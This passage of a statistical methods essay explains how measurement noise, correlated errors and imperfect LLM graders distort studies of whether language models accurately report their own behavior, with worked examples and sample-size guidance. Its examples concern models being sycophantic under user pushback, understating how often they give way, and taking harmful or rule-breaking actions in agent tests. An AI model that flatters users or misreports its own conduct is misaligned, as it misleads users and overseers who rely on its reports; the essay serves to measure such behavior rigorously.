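Much of this pattern would appear even if models reported their reasons perfectly. If safety contributes 1.1 to a choice and efficacy 1.0, a small error in either measured weight can reverse their order, and the researcher will then mark a correct answer as wrong. A small error would not reverse the order if safety contributed 2.0 and efficacy 0.5. A study in which many of the weights are close will therefore find less accurate self-reports than one in which they are far apart, even if the models are equally good at describing themselves.

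But random error in the weights is probably not the main cause. Each fit used 4,800 responses to estimate four weights and a constant, which should make the weights fairly precise. The choice of rule doesn't seem to matter much either, since the drivers from the simple weighted sum matched those from the more flexible rules 93% to 96% of the time. The models' answers were less stable. When Freedman and Toni repeated a problem with the options or attributes in a different order, or sampled again without changing it, two responses named the same attribute 62% of the time and made the same choice 73% of the time. A single set of weights can't reproduce all of that variation.

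They also tested directly whether the named attribute or the driver better explained the model's choice. In 314 cases where the two differed, they removed the information about one of them and asked again. Removing the driver changed the choice in 59% of cases, while removing the attribute the model had named changed it in 36%. So at least some of the mismatches were mistakes by the models rather than errors in the fitted weights, although this test covered only three combinations of model and topic.

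### How people do on the same task

Plunkett and colleagues compare their trained models with people, and give about 0.80 as the highest known correlation for people. That number comes from Morris and colleagues, who had people make 100 choices between options with nine attributes and then report how much weight they gave each attribute. The average correlation within a person was 0.80 in one study of rental homes, 0.86 in a second and 0.57 in a study of movies. The researchers described the home studies to 147 decision scientists, who predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average.

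These figures aren't directly comparable with the trained models' 0.74 and 0.75, because Morris and colleagues calculated a correlation for each person and averaged them, while Plunkett and colleagues pooled the attributes of all the characters. About half of the people in the home studies relied on a single attribute, and anyone who named it correctly got a correlation close to 1. Without these people, the averages fall to 0.75 and 0.82. The closest equivalent to a pooled correlation in the human data is a standardized regression slope, which is 0.65 and 0.74 for homes and 0.52 for movies. By that measure, the trained models did at least as well as people, but people had to report weights that nobody had taught them, without any training in self-description.

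The human correlations also have unknown ceilings. Morris and colleagues confirmed that their method recovered the right weights for simulated decision makers, but this doesn't show how repeatable real people's fitted weights were. The result for movies could be lower because people know less about their taste in movies, or because their weights were harder to measure. The movies were real, and a movie with a good plot probably tends to have good dialogue too, which makes it difficult to tell from someone's choices which of the two they care about.

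Comparing people's reports with those of observers avoids this difficulty. Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer to work out the weights. The observers' estimates correlated less well with the fitted weights than the choosers' own reports did, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for movies. As in *Looking Inward*, noise can't explain this advantage, because both sets of reports were compared with the same measurements. Plunkett and colleagues didn't run this test for native weights, and a second model that had seen the same choices might have done just as well.

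## When does noise make a self-report look better or reverse a comparison?

When researchers score two sets of predictions against the same measured behavior, noise lowers both correlations by the same factor, so it shouldn't change their order. But when they compare two models, or one model before and after training, each set of behavior has its own reliability, and the less accurate self-report can score higher. Noise can also raise a score above its true value, most obviously when the report and the measured behavior share some errors.

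### Two models with different ceilings

Suppose two models take the pushback test, with 10 conversations per subject. One is the firmer model, which gives way 20% of the time on average and whose measured rates have a reliability of 0.50. The other gives way 30% of the time on average, but its true rates spread by about 24 points across subjects, so its measured rates have a reliability of 0.80. The firmer model describes itself better. Its reports correlate with its true rates at 0.75, compared with 0.65 for the other model. The experimenters should expect to observe

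firmer model: 0.75 × √0.50 = 0.53

more variable model: 0.65 × √0.80 = 0.58

The order is wrong, and a reader couldn't tell from the design, since both models had the same number of conversations. The ceiling is 0.71 for the firmer model and 0.89 for the other, so the firmer model's true correlation would have to be about 26% higher for the measured correlations to be equal. Adding subjects would make the wrong order look more certain. Comparisons between two traits or two behavioral tests can go wrong in the same way.

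Dividing each correlation by its own ceiling restores the right order on average, but may not in a single study. With 57 subjects, the corrected difference of 0.10 has a margin of error of roughly 0.33, even if both reliabilities are known exactly. The reliabilities are usually estimates too, which adds further error. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* simulated psychological experiments in which the true correlation was 0.80, and the corrected correlations ranged from 0.38 to 1.72.

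Making the reliabilities equal before comparing the models is safer. The firmer model has a noise ratio of 10, so 40 conversations per subject would raise its reliability to 0.80. The expected correlations would then be 0.67 and 0.58, which are in the right order without any correction. A pilot run with each model is enough to estimate the noise ratios and choose how many conversations to use.

### Before and after training

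Training can change the ceiling that noise places on a model's observed correlation, so it is easy to mistake a change in behavior for a change in self-knowledge. Suppose a model's true rates average 30% with a spread of 15 points, and its reports correlate with them at 0.50. With 10 conversations per subject, the expected observed correlation is 0.37. If training widens the spread to 25 points, reliability rises from 0.55 to 0.81, and the expected observed correlation rises to 0.45 even though the reports still correlate with the true rates at 0.50.

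Self-reports can also appear more accurate when a model's choices become more consistent. In the example of decision weights estimated from 50 choices, more consistent choices raised the reliability of the weights from about 0.6 to 0.85. If fine-tuning increased consistency by this much, the measured correlation between the reports and the weights would rise from 0.46 to 0.55, even if the true correlation stayed at 0.60.

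Noise can also make a model's self-reports look less accurate after training. If a developer trains the model until it gives way only 10% of the time, with a spread of 5 points, reliability falls to 0.22. A true correlation of 0.50 would then appear as 0.24, and the developer might conclude that reducing the sycophancy had damaged the model's self-knowledge.

Training can change behavior, as it did in Blandfort and Pawar's study, so researchers have to measure behavior again afterwards and re-estimate the reliability of the measurement. In the first example, they would need about 35 conversations per subject before training to match the reliability of 10 conversations per subject after it.

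Comparing correlations before and after training can mislead even without measurement noise. Suppose the model's reports typically miss its true rates by 15 points both before and after training, and the misses are unrelated to the true rates. If the standard deviation of the true rates across subjects grows from 15 points to 25, the true correlation rises from 0.71 to 0.86. The reports separate the subjects better after training, but only because the true rates are further apart. The average squared error, after subtracting sampling noise, would still be 0.0225, so researchers claiming that training improved self-knowledge should report this error alongside the correlation.

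### Errors that report and behavior share

The attenuation formula assumes that errors in the report have nothing to do with errors in the measured behavior. If they do, their covariance no longer drops out of the derivation. Errors make up a share 1 − R of the variance of each measure, so the formula gains a second term:

observed r = true r × √(R of report × R of behavior) + r(errors) × √((1 − R of report) × (1 − R of behavior))

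*Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error and its estimation* (Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde, 2020) derives an equivalent formula for laboratory measurements. In these measurements, one mistake in preparing a blood or tissue sample can distort the measured level of every substance in it.

Suppose a model's self-reports have no relation to its true rates, both measures have a reliability of 0.60, and their errors correlate at 0.50. The expected observed correlation is then 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20, all of it from the correlated errors. Spearman's correction, which is meant to remove the effect of noise, divides this by 0.60 and raises it to 0.33.

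When the two reliabilities are equal, the formula reduces to

observed r = R × true r + (1 − R) × r(errors)

which is a weighted average of the true correlation and the correlation between the errors. Noise therefore inflates the result whenever the errors agree more closely than the true scores do. It can also change the sign. In the example, a true correlation of −0.20 would appear as +0.08. Errors can oppose each other as well. Saccenti and colleagues mention software that separates two overlapping chemical signals and wrongly credits one with part of the other. If the errors correlated at −0.50, a true correlation of 0.50 would shrink to 0.10.

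In tests of self-knowledge, the most likely source of shared error is measuring the self-report and the behavior in the same conversation. If the model happens to start a conversation in a deferential tone, it may describe itself as deferential and then defer to the user, even if it usually does neither. This may partly explain why Kocielnik and colleagues found much better agreement when the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation.

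Using the same grader for self-reports and behavior can also make them appear to agree more than they do. Suppose a language model grades both a written self-description and the behavior of the model it describes, and mistakes polite hedging for weakness. It will rate weakness too high in both for the subjects where the described model hedges most. A similar shared error may help explain why the model judges in Contreras's study agreed more closely with self-descriptions of responsiveness.

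The remedy is to take the two measurements in separate conversations, with different graders and different formats. If the behavioral test uses yes-or-no answers, for instance, the self-report should use a percentage, so that a habit of answering "yes" can't raise both measurements.

Repeating the whole study helps with errors that last for only one run. Suppose the true correlation is 0.30 and everything else is as above. Reports and behavior should correlate at 0.38 when they come from the same run, but at only 0.18 when they come from different runs. Dividing by 0.60 gives 0.63 for the same run and the correct 0.30 for different runs. A common variant averages both kinds of correlation. *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes*, a study of yeast genes, used the geometric mean of all four correlations between two measurements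 of one quantity and two of the other. Here, dividing that mean by 0.60 would give 0.44, which is too high, so Yule was right to prefer cross-run correlations alone.

Repeated measurements won't reveal that a grader misreads hedging the same way every time. Saccenti and colleagues give a correction that subtracts the shared error, but researchers can use it only if they know how large that error is. Usually the only practical way to find out is to use a second grader with different weaknesses.

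### Graders that miss cases and raise false alarms

Grading mistakes can distort a comparison even when the self-report doesn't share them. The *sensitivity* of a grader is the share of real cases that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of the other conversations that it correctly leaves unflagged. Suppose the grader for the pushback test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and the model gives way in 5% of conversations. Then

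measured rate = 0.90 × 5% + 0.05 × 95% = 9.3%

The model holds firm in 95% of conversations and gives way in 5%, so more than half of the conversations flagged as sycophantic are false alarms. These errors raise the measured rate to about 9%. A correct self-report of 5% will therefore seem to understate the model's sycophancy by almost half, while an incorrect report of 9% will seem accurate.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the direction of the bias depends on the true rate. When the behavior is rare, false alarms outnumber missed cases and the measured rate is too high. The reverse happens when the behavior is common. With this grader, the two errors cancel out at a true rate of 33%. If the model gives way 60% of the time in some subject, the grader will measure 56%. Perfectly accurate self-reports would therefore look too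 low in subjects where the model rarely gives way and too high where it often does.

Grader error is a much bigger problem for claims about levels than for correlations. If sensitivity and specificity are the same in every subject, grader error affects a correlation only by lowering reliability, but it could by itself make a model appear to understate its misbehavior by four points. This problem does not affect Blandfort and Pawar's evidence of understatement, because they compared two kinds of report and neither involved a grader.

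Grading more conversations makes the wrong estimate look more certain. With 1,000 graded conversations, the 95% interval around 9.3% runs from about 7.5% to 11%, which excludes the true rate of 5%. Split halves would also give similar rates, because the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes in both.

A grader with low sensitivity has the opposite effect. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a language model that checked the work of automated transaction agents and caught only about a fifth of one kind of problem. A grader with that sensitivity and no false alarms would measure a true misbehavior rate of 30% as 6%, so a model that accurately reported 30% would appear to overreport its misbehavior.

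### Checking a sample by hand

To detect such a bias, people have to read some of the conversations and decide for themselves whether the model gave way. Their labels provide estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and inverting the formula above gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, which comes from the study of imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

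In the example, this is 0.0425/0.85, or 5%. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Any error in the numerator grows by a factor of 1/J.

For rare behavior, the corrected rate can be imprecise. Suppose people check 200 randomly chosen conversations and find that the model gives way in about 10. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the corrected rate of 5% has a margin of error of about 3.6 points, however many conversations the grader has scored. About nine-tenths of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of the grader's specificity. Ignoring the grader and counting the cases among the 200 hand-checked conversations would be more precise, with a margin of 3.0 points.

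A newer method, *prediction-powered inference*, starts from the hand-counted rate and adds a fraction of the difference between the grader's rate in all the conversations and its rate in the hand-checked ones. In this example, it would reduce the margin to about 2.3 points.

Hand-checking also fails when too few labels support one of the error rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated how often language models recommended products that weren't in a catalog. For one catalog of movies, specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. If the grader flags nothing, as happened in one part of *Catching One in Five*, there is no signal to correct. A reported rate of zero is then very weak evidence of how often the behavior occurs, and a model that admits to some misbehavior may be right.

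People checking the grader shouldn't see its verdict before giving their own. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labeling form displayed the verdict, which pulls people toward agreeing with it. The grader will appear more accurate than it is, and the correction for its errors will be too small.

The correction also assumes that the grader is equally accurate wherever researchers use it. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a language model judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made the same point. Its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968 on hand-checked pairs, but none of those pairs consisted of two comments by human reviewers. Applying the correction to such pairs therefore meant assuming that the same error rates held, which the paper calls plausible but untested.

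This assumption can fail badly between models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had the language model Mistral Large grade two models' answers to biology questions. Mistral Large's J was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3's. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, applying the same correction to both models gave a clearly negative difference in accuracy when the true difference was positive.

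The same could easily happen in a test of self-reports. Suppose model A gives way in 10% of conversations and model B in 8%, and both report this correctly. Model B is more polite when it holds firm, so the grader's specificity is 95% for A but only 90% for B. If its sensitivity is 90% for both, it will measure rates of 13.5% for A and 16.4% for B. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 10% for A and 13.4% for B. Model A then looks honest, while B falsely appears to understate its sycophancy and to give way more often than A.

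Lee and colleagues recommend the Rogan–Gladen estimator partly because it works even when the hand-checked conversations differ from the rest, provided that the grader's errors depend only on the true label. Fiedler's results show that this condition may not hold. For self-report studies, the best course is to hand-check a random sample of each model's own conversations and to draw a new sample after any training that might change the model's style.

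### Significant results from small studies

With 25 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.40 to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level. Suppose self-descriptions have a true correlation of 0.40 with behavior and the ceiling is 0.65, roughly the average in Contreras's study. The expected observed correlation is then only 0.26, so a study can reach significance only if its result is well above that by chance. The table compares this case with one where everything is measured without error. The figures are approximate and count only positive correlations as significant.

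| | Expected correlation | Chance of significance | Average significant correlation | The same, corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measurement error | 0.40 | 51% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Ceiling of 0.65 | 0.26 | 24% | 0.49 | 0.76 |

Correcting a correlation for noise works on average over all studies, but not over just the studies in which chance raised the result. A researcher who gets a significant correlation of 0.49 from noisy ratings might assume that noise can only have weakened it, and correct it to 0.76, which is almost twice the true value.

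Eric Loken and Andrew Gelman warned against this reasoning in *Measurement error and the replication crisis* (*Science*, 2017). In an interview about the article, Gelman (2017) described the fallacy as the belief that a finding is stronger evidence because it reached significance despite the noise. He argued that such a finding is more likely to be an overestimate and may even have the wrong sign.

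The article also included a simulation, long disputed, with a true correlation of 0.15, samples of 50, and two measures, each with a reliability of 0.80. Its graph seemed to show that adding noise in small studies usually makes significant correlations larger. In *Deconstructing ‘Measurement error and the replication crisis’*, Haslbeck objected that noise lowers the expected correlation at every sample size. After corresponding with Loken and Gelman, he reported that they meant their argument to apply only when researchers select significant results.

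Replication Index's *Random Measurement Error and the Replication Crisis* (2023), a critique on a psychology blog, reran the simulation 10,000 times. Among the significant noisy correlations, 59% were larger than the correlation in the same data before noise was added. But this comparison required only the noisy result to be significant, which favors the noisy result. The critique then simulated two laboratories that each published only their significant results, one using a measure with a reliability of 0.80 and the other 0.50. The laboratory with the more reliable measure had the larger correlation 51% of the time, so noise gave no advantage. A follow-up, *Loken and Gelman are still wrong* (2023), fixed the reliability at 0.80 in every sample and again found smaller correlations with noise, even among significant results.

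The critics are right about correlations. In the table, the average significant correlation is slightly lower with noise than without it. But Loken and Gelman's practical warning still holds. Noise lowers the expected correlation much more than it lowers the average significant one, so when the data are noisy, a significant result is further above what a repeat of the same study would find, and it can't serve as a lower limit on the true correlation.

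For errors in percentage points, noise makes significant results larger. Suppose a model gives way in 30% of law conversations but reports 25%. Sampling noise doesn't shrink this 5-point gap on average, but with 10 conversations the measured gap would have to be about 28 points to be significant, more than five times the true gap. With 90 conversations, about 10 points would be enough. In Replication Index's simulations of unstandardized effects (effects in the original units), when the precise and the noisy measure both gave a significant result, the noisy one was larger 90% of the time.

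Selection bias gets worse when researchers can choose among several noisy measures of the same behavior, such as word counts, human ratings and scores from different model judges. In another of the blog's simulations, a single measure with a reliability of 0.50 produced a significant result 11% of the time. With two such measures, at least one was significant 19% of the time. Perfectly reliable measures would have agreed, so adding a second would not have raised the chance of a significant result.

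In another article, Gelman (2017) recommends reporting all results, not only the significant ones. For a self-report study, that means reporting results for every trait, test and grader. Researchers who want to confirm a surprising correlation should also test new models. Running more conversations with the same 25 models would produce new measurement errors, but it wouldn't show whether the correlation was due to chance in which models the study included.

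## How many samples and conditions are needed, and how wide are the intervals?

A self-report study has two sample sizes. The number of responses per condition, n, determines how reliable the measured rates are. The number of conditions determines how precisely researchers can estimate the correlation between those rates and the self-reports. The best balance between the two sample sizes depends on the noise ratio k and on what the researchers want to claim.

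### Responses per condition

Rearranging R = n/(n + k) gives the number of responses that a chosen reliability requires:

n = kR / (1 − R)

For the firmer model, whose k is 10, a reliability of 0.80 requires 40 conversations per subject, 0.90 requires 90 and 0.95 requires 190. For the model that gave way only 1% of the time, k is 98, so even a reliability of 0.80 requires about 390 conversations per subject.

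Experimenters have to estimate k from a pilot run, and the estimate is imprecise when the pilot is small. Suppose 30 subjects with 10 conversations each give an estimated reliability of 0.50, which puts k at 10. The usual 95% interval for that reliability, based on the ratio of the variance between subjects to the variance within them, runs from about 0.19 to 0.73. The corresponding range for k is about 4 to 42, so it is prudent to plan for a k well above the estimate.

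Claims about the rate in a single condition need a different formula. To have an 80% chance of telling two true rates p and q apart at the 5% significance level, experimenters need this many responses in each condition:

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Telling 10% from 30% takes about 59 responses per condition, but telling 1% from 3% takes about 765, which would be nearly 17,600 conversations for 23 subjects. Small differences need more responses because the sample-size formula divides by the squared difference. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives the same rule for people who vote between two models' answers, where halving the lead that researchers want to detect quadruples the number of votes they need.

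If a behavior never occurs in n responses, its true rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no occurrences in n responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is an approximate 95% upper bound on the rate.

In the study by Blandfort and Pawar, GPT-5.5 took no harmful action in 480 runs, which puts an upper bound of about 0.6% on its average rate of harmful actions. Each of the 24 scenario variants had only 20 runs, so the upper bound for any single variant is about 14%. Lowering that bound to 1% for every variant would take about 300 clean runs of each, or 7,200 in total. The evidence is weaker still for DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning, which never broke the airline's rules in eight episodes of each of seven tasks. Its true rate of violations on any one task could be as high as 31%.

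### Number of conditions

The usual interval for a correlation relies on a transformation by the statistician Ronald Fisher. Sample correlations have a skewed distribution when the true correlation is far from zero, and the transformation stretches the scale so that the error is about the same size everywhere:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

With C independent conditions, z has a standard error of about 1/√(C − 3). Researchers add and subtract 1.96 standard errors and convert the two ends back into correlations. For an observed correlation of 0.50, this gives:

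| Conditions | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 7 | −0.41 to 0.91 |
| 23 | 0.11 to 0.76 |
| 57 | 0.28 to 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 |

For one model on the seven airline tasks, a correlation of 0.50 is compatible with a very wide range of true correlations. Blandfort and Pawar therefore drew their conclusions from averages over many combinations of model and test.

The same transformation gives the number of conditions that a study needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation at the 5% level,

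C = (2.80 / z)² + 3

where z is the transformed value of the correlation that the researchers expect to observe, which is the true correlation times √R. Detecting a true correlation of 0.40 takes 47 conditions without noise and 96 when the reliability is 0.50. Detecting a true correlation of 0.20 takes 194 even without noise.

This formula requires the correlation with the human ratings, which already includes the effect of their noise. Contreras's figure of about 50 models for confirming a correlation of 0.40 is right if 0.40 is that correlation. If 0.40 were instead the true correlation between self-described and actual verbosity, the expected correlation with equally noisy ratings would be only 0.22, and a study would need about 154 models. Collecting more ratings per model would be far easier than finding 154 suitable models.

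### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose the experimenters can run 1,000 conversations, k is 10, and the true correlation is 0.40. They can use a few subjects with many conversations each or many subjects with a few each. The last column shows roughly how precisely each design would estimate its own ceiling.

| Subjects × conversations | Reliability | Expected correlation | Chance of detecting it | Typical 95% interval for the ceiling |
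|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 × 40 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 42% | 0.82 to 0.95 |
| 100 × 10 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 82% | 0.58 to 0.80 |
| 500 × 2 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 96% | 0 to 0.55 |

For detecting a relation, spreading the conversations thinly wins, although it makes each measured rate very noisy. Noise shrinks the expected correlation by √R, while the standard error shrinks roughly with √C. The chance of detection therefore depends on R × C. If T is the total number of conversations, C is T/n, and

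R × C = T / (n + k)

Every extra conversation per subject makes this smaller, but once n is well below k, there is little left to gain. Using 1,000 subjects with one conversation each would raise the chance of detection only from 96% to 97%.

*When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) found a similar pattern in a consumer survey that language models answered. For the same total number of responses, 20 wordings with 5 repeats each were more likely to detect a difference than 5 wordings with 20 repeats each, for nearly every model. Neither design worked well for models that almost always or almost never answered "yes". Educational testing has a comparable trade-off. *Group-Level Inference with Micro-Assessments* (2026) calculates that the same precision takes about 500 people with a 10-item test or about 400 with a 100-item test, so making the test ten times as long reduces the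 number of people needed by only a fifth.

The 500 × 2 design, however, would probably show only that the self-reports have some relation to behavior, not how accurate they are, because the ceiling could be almost anything up to 0.55. On a fixed budget, about k conversations per subject, or 10 in this example, give the most precise estimate of the variance of the true rates. With fewer, noise obscures the differences between subjects, and with more, there are too few subjects to show how much the rates vary. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives a similar balance for language models that act as judges, where the best number of items rises with the differences between items and falls with the noise in repeated judgments.

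More conversations per subject also make sense when the supply of conditions is limited. A researcher who has already used all 57 MMLU subjects, or every model worth comparing, can raise the expected correlation only by measuring each one more precisely. Someone who wants to know the rate in law itself, rather than how well self-reports track rates across subjects, needs about 320 conversations in law to measure a rate of 30% to within 5 points.

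Adding a condition may also take extra work, because someone has to write the scenarios and collect another self-report. If that work equals the work of collecting c responses, the best number of responses per condition for detecting a correlation is n = √(c × k). If k is 10 and c is 40, n is 20.

### Related questions, models and tests

These formulas assume that the conditions are independent and that each response within a condition is an independent draw. Questions about the same passage, or models from the same developer, provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

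Miller (2024) measured the effect in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, using DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When he allowed for the shared passages, the standard error of an average score rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, making the average only about as precise as one from 1,000 independent questions. On RACE-H, which has about three questions per passage, the standard error rose by only 10%. Miller recommends publishing the number of clusters (here, passages) along with the number of questions. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, implements his clustered standard errors and power calculations.

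Miller also recommends repeating questions only until the remaining chance variation is small compared with the differences between questions. In the pushback example, where rates spread by 30 points across the questions within a subject, running each question five times instead of once cuts the error variance of a subject's rate by 42%. Using five times as many questions requires the same number of runs and cuts the variance by 80%.

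Reading a model's probabilities for single-token answers makes repeated sampling unnecessary. Contreras had these probabilities for seven models, and the questionnaire scores calculated from them correlated at 0.999 with his averages over 30 runs.

Two models' average rates are easier to compare when both models answer the same questions. In one of Miller's examples, two models' scores each have a variance of 1/12 across questions and correlate at 0.5. He concludes that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. Under his assumptions, the difference between the two scores has a variance of 1/12 rather than the 1/9 he uses, so the correct number is 727.

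In studies across models, similarity within model families widens the intervals only if related models are alike in both their self-reports and their behavior. Suppose 24 models come from six developers, four from each, and models from the same developer correlate at 0.6 on both measures. If self-reports and behavior are unrelated, their correlation will vary by chance about as much as it would with 12 independent models. The same similarity within Contreras's four larger families would make his 25 models equivalent to about 18 independent ones and widen the intervals by roughly a fifth.

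Blandfort and Pawar calculated their intervals by resampling model-test pairs, which treats the pairs as independent. But results on the same test resemble each other because every model answers the same questions. With the exact items shown, their interval for the effect of asking models about themselves instead of AI agents in general ran from 0.10 lower to 0.03 higher. A calculation not in the paper, which treats the nine tests as the sample and uses the published average for each, gives an interval from about 0.18 lower to 0.10 higher.

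The wider interval is the right one for a claim about behavioral tests in general, and it changes what Blandfort and Pawar could conclude. They had decided in advance that an upper end below 0.05 would rule out a meaningful advantage for self-prediction. The published interval meets that condition, but the wider one does not.

### Intervals for a corrected correlation

A corrected correlation contains error from both the observed correlation and the estimated ceiling. The common shortcut divides both ends of the observed interval by the ceiling, as if the ceiling were known exactly. *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error* (Moss, 2019) tested a method that also treats the reliabilities as known, using simulated samples of 50 to 400 people and reliabilities estimated separately from the correlation. The method's 95% intervals contained the true value only 82% of the time on average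 and were reasonably accurate only in the samples of 400.

Moss proposed a method that allows for error in all three estimates. Its intervals contained the true value 97% of the time, but they can be very wide. In *Inference for correlations corrected for attenuation*, Moss later called the method "extremely conservative and basically useless". He now suggests the *delta method*, which approximates the error of a calculated result from the errors of the numbers used to calculate it.

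In most self-report studies, the correlation and the reliability are calculated from the same measured rates, so their errors are related. If the experimenters happen to pick subjects in which the model's behavior varies unusually widely, both the observed correlation and the estimated ceiling will be too high, and dividing the correlation by the ceiling cancels part of the error.

How badly the shortcut fails therefore depends on the design. Suppose the true correlation is 0.60. By the delta method, the shortcut gives an interval of about the right width with 100 subjects and 10 conversations per subject. With 500 subjects and two conversations per subject, a typical shortcut interval would run from 0.40 to 0.80, but the correct one would run from about 0.3 to 0.9.

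Resampling handles both kinds of error without a formula:

1. Draw as many conditions as the study had, at random and with replacement. Each one brings along its self-report and all its responses.
2. Recalculate the observed correlation, the reliability and the corrected correlation.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the corrected values.

Drawing new responses within each condition as well would add the sampling noise a second time, which is the same mistake as simulating repeats from measured rates. If the conditions come in families, such as models from one developer, the researcher should draw whole families. Resampling doesn't give a trustworthy interval when the study is very small. With seven tasks, for example, each draw contains fewer than five different tasks on average.

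Comparing the ends of a published interval before and after correction can show whether it includes the uncertainty of the reliability. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) corrects a regression coefficient estimated from simulated users, which means dividing by the reliability itself rather than its square root. The interval was 0.788 to 0.955 before the correction and 0.915 to 1.109 after it. According to the paper, the second interval includes the uncertainty of the reliability. But both ends grew by a factor of 1.161, as they would if they were divided by a fixed reliability of 0.86. Either the uncertainty was negligible or the calculation left it out.

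### Values above 1 and reliabilities near zero

Moss gives the example of 488 sixth-graders who completed two self-image questionnaires. The scores correlated at 0.57, and the reliabilities were 0.56 and 0.55, so the corrected correlation is 1.03. His 95% interval is 0.84 to 1, compared with 0.92 to 1 when the reliabilities are treated as known. The two questionnaires may still measure different things, since a true correlation of 0.85 could also have produced the corrected value of 1.03.

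In a 2005 paper on the correction, the psychologist Eric Charles similarly argued that researchers need the range of true values that could have produced the observed result, not the range of results that a given true value would produce. *Correction for attenuation*, an online survey of these methods, objects that confidence intervals have always meant the former, so the misconception Charles corrected was his own. His advice is sound either way, so the interval can end at 1, though the estimate should stay at 1.03.

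Low reliability causes more trouble than values above 1. With seven tasks, eight episodes per task and a k of 10, the estimated reliability would be zero or negative about a quarter of the time, which would leave the corrected correlation undefined. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) flags or discards data splits whose halves don't correlate positively. Discarding such cases during resampling makes the interval too narrow, because they reflect how uncertain the ceiling is. If they make up more than a few percent of the draws, it is better not to publish a corrected value.

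Even when every estimate is positive, the corrected values have a long upper tail, because when the ceiling is low, a small drop in it raises the corrected value a lot. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026), a paper about how people use prior probabilities, warns that the delta method overstates a study's power for ratios like this one. It recommends simulation or a *Fieller interval*, which avoids dividing by an uncertain number.

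To build a Fieller-type interval for a self-report study, the researcher takes each candidate true correlation c, calculates r − c√R in every resample, and keeps c if the middle 95% of these differences includes zero. When the reliability R is close to zero, this procedure may keep every value from −1 to 1, which correctly shows that the data cannot narrow down the true correlation.

### From pilot to publication

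Suppose a developer wants to know whether the firmer model can report which subjects it gives way in, and would care about a true correlation of 0.40 or more. The developer first runs a pilot with 30 subjects and 10 conversations per subject, each about a different question. After subtracting the sampling variance, it estimates a reliability of 0.50 and a k of 10.

During the pilot, researchers look only at the behavior, not at the self-reports, so they can't choose a sample size that favors a particular answer. They can also count the pilot conversations toward the main study.

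MMLU has 57 subjects. Even with perfect measurement, 57 conditions give only an 88% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.40. With 40 conversations per subject, the chance is 79% if k is 10 but only 70% if k is 20. With 90 conversations per subject, it is 84% if k is 10 and 80% if k is 20. Because the pilot leaves k so uncertain, the researchers choose 90, for a total of 5,130 conversations. A conversation counts only if the model's initial answer is correct, so if the model gets three-quarters of the questions right, they need about 120 questions per subject.

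Before the main run, the developer writes down which correlation they will base their conclusion on and how they will treat a self-report that is the same for every subject. They collect the self-reports in separate conversations. Because they plan to ask the model only once in practice, they use a single answer per subject and correct only for noise in the behavior.

They might then publish these figures:

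| What to publish | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Conditions | 57 subjects, treated as independent |
| Responses per condition | 90, each about a different question |
| Reliability of the measured rates | 0.88 (0.83 to 0.92) |
| Source of the reliability | Sampling variance subtracted; covers new questions, but not new wordings |
| Ceiling | 0.94 |
| Observed correlation | 0.36 (0.11 to 0.57) |
| Corrected correlation | 0.38 (0.12 to 0.61) |
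| Average self-report minus average measured rate | −6 points (−9 to −3) |

In this example, the self-reports contain some information about where the model gives way, but they are far from perfect, and measurement noise explains almost none of the shortfall. The model also understates how often it gives way overall.

If the number of usable responses differs between subjects, researchers should report its range and harmonic mean. If a language model grades the conversations, they should also report the grader's sensitivity and specificity. They should release the self-reports and the number of responses and cases for every condition, so that others can recalculate the ceiling under different assumptions. Blandfort and Pawar released their measurements and predictions, so anyone can do this without querying the models again.
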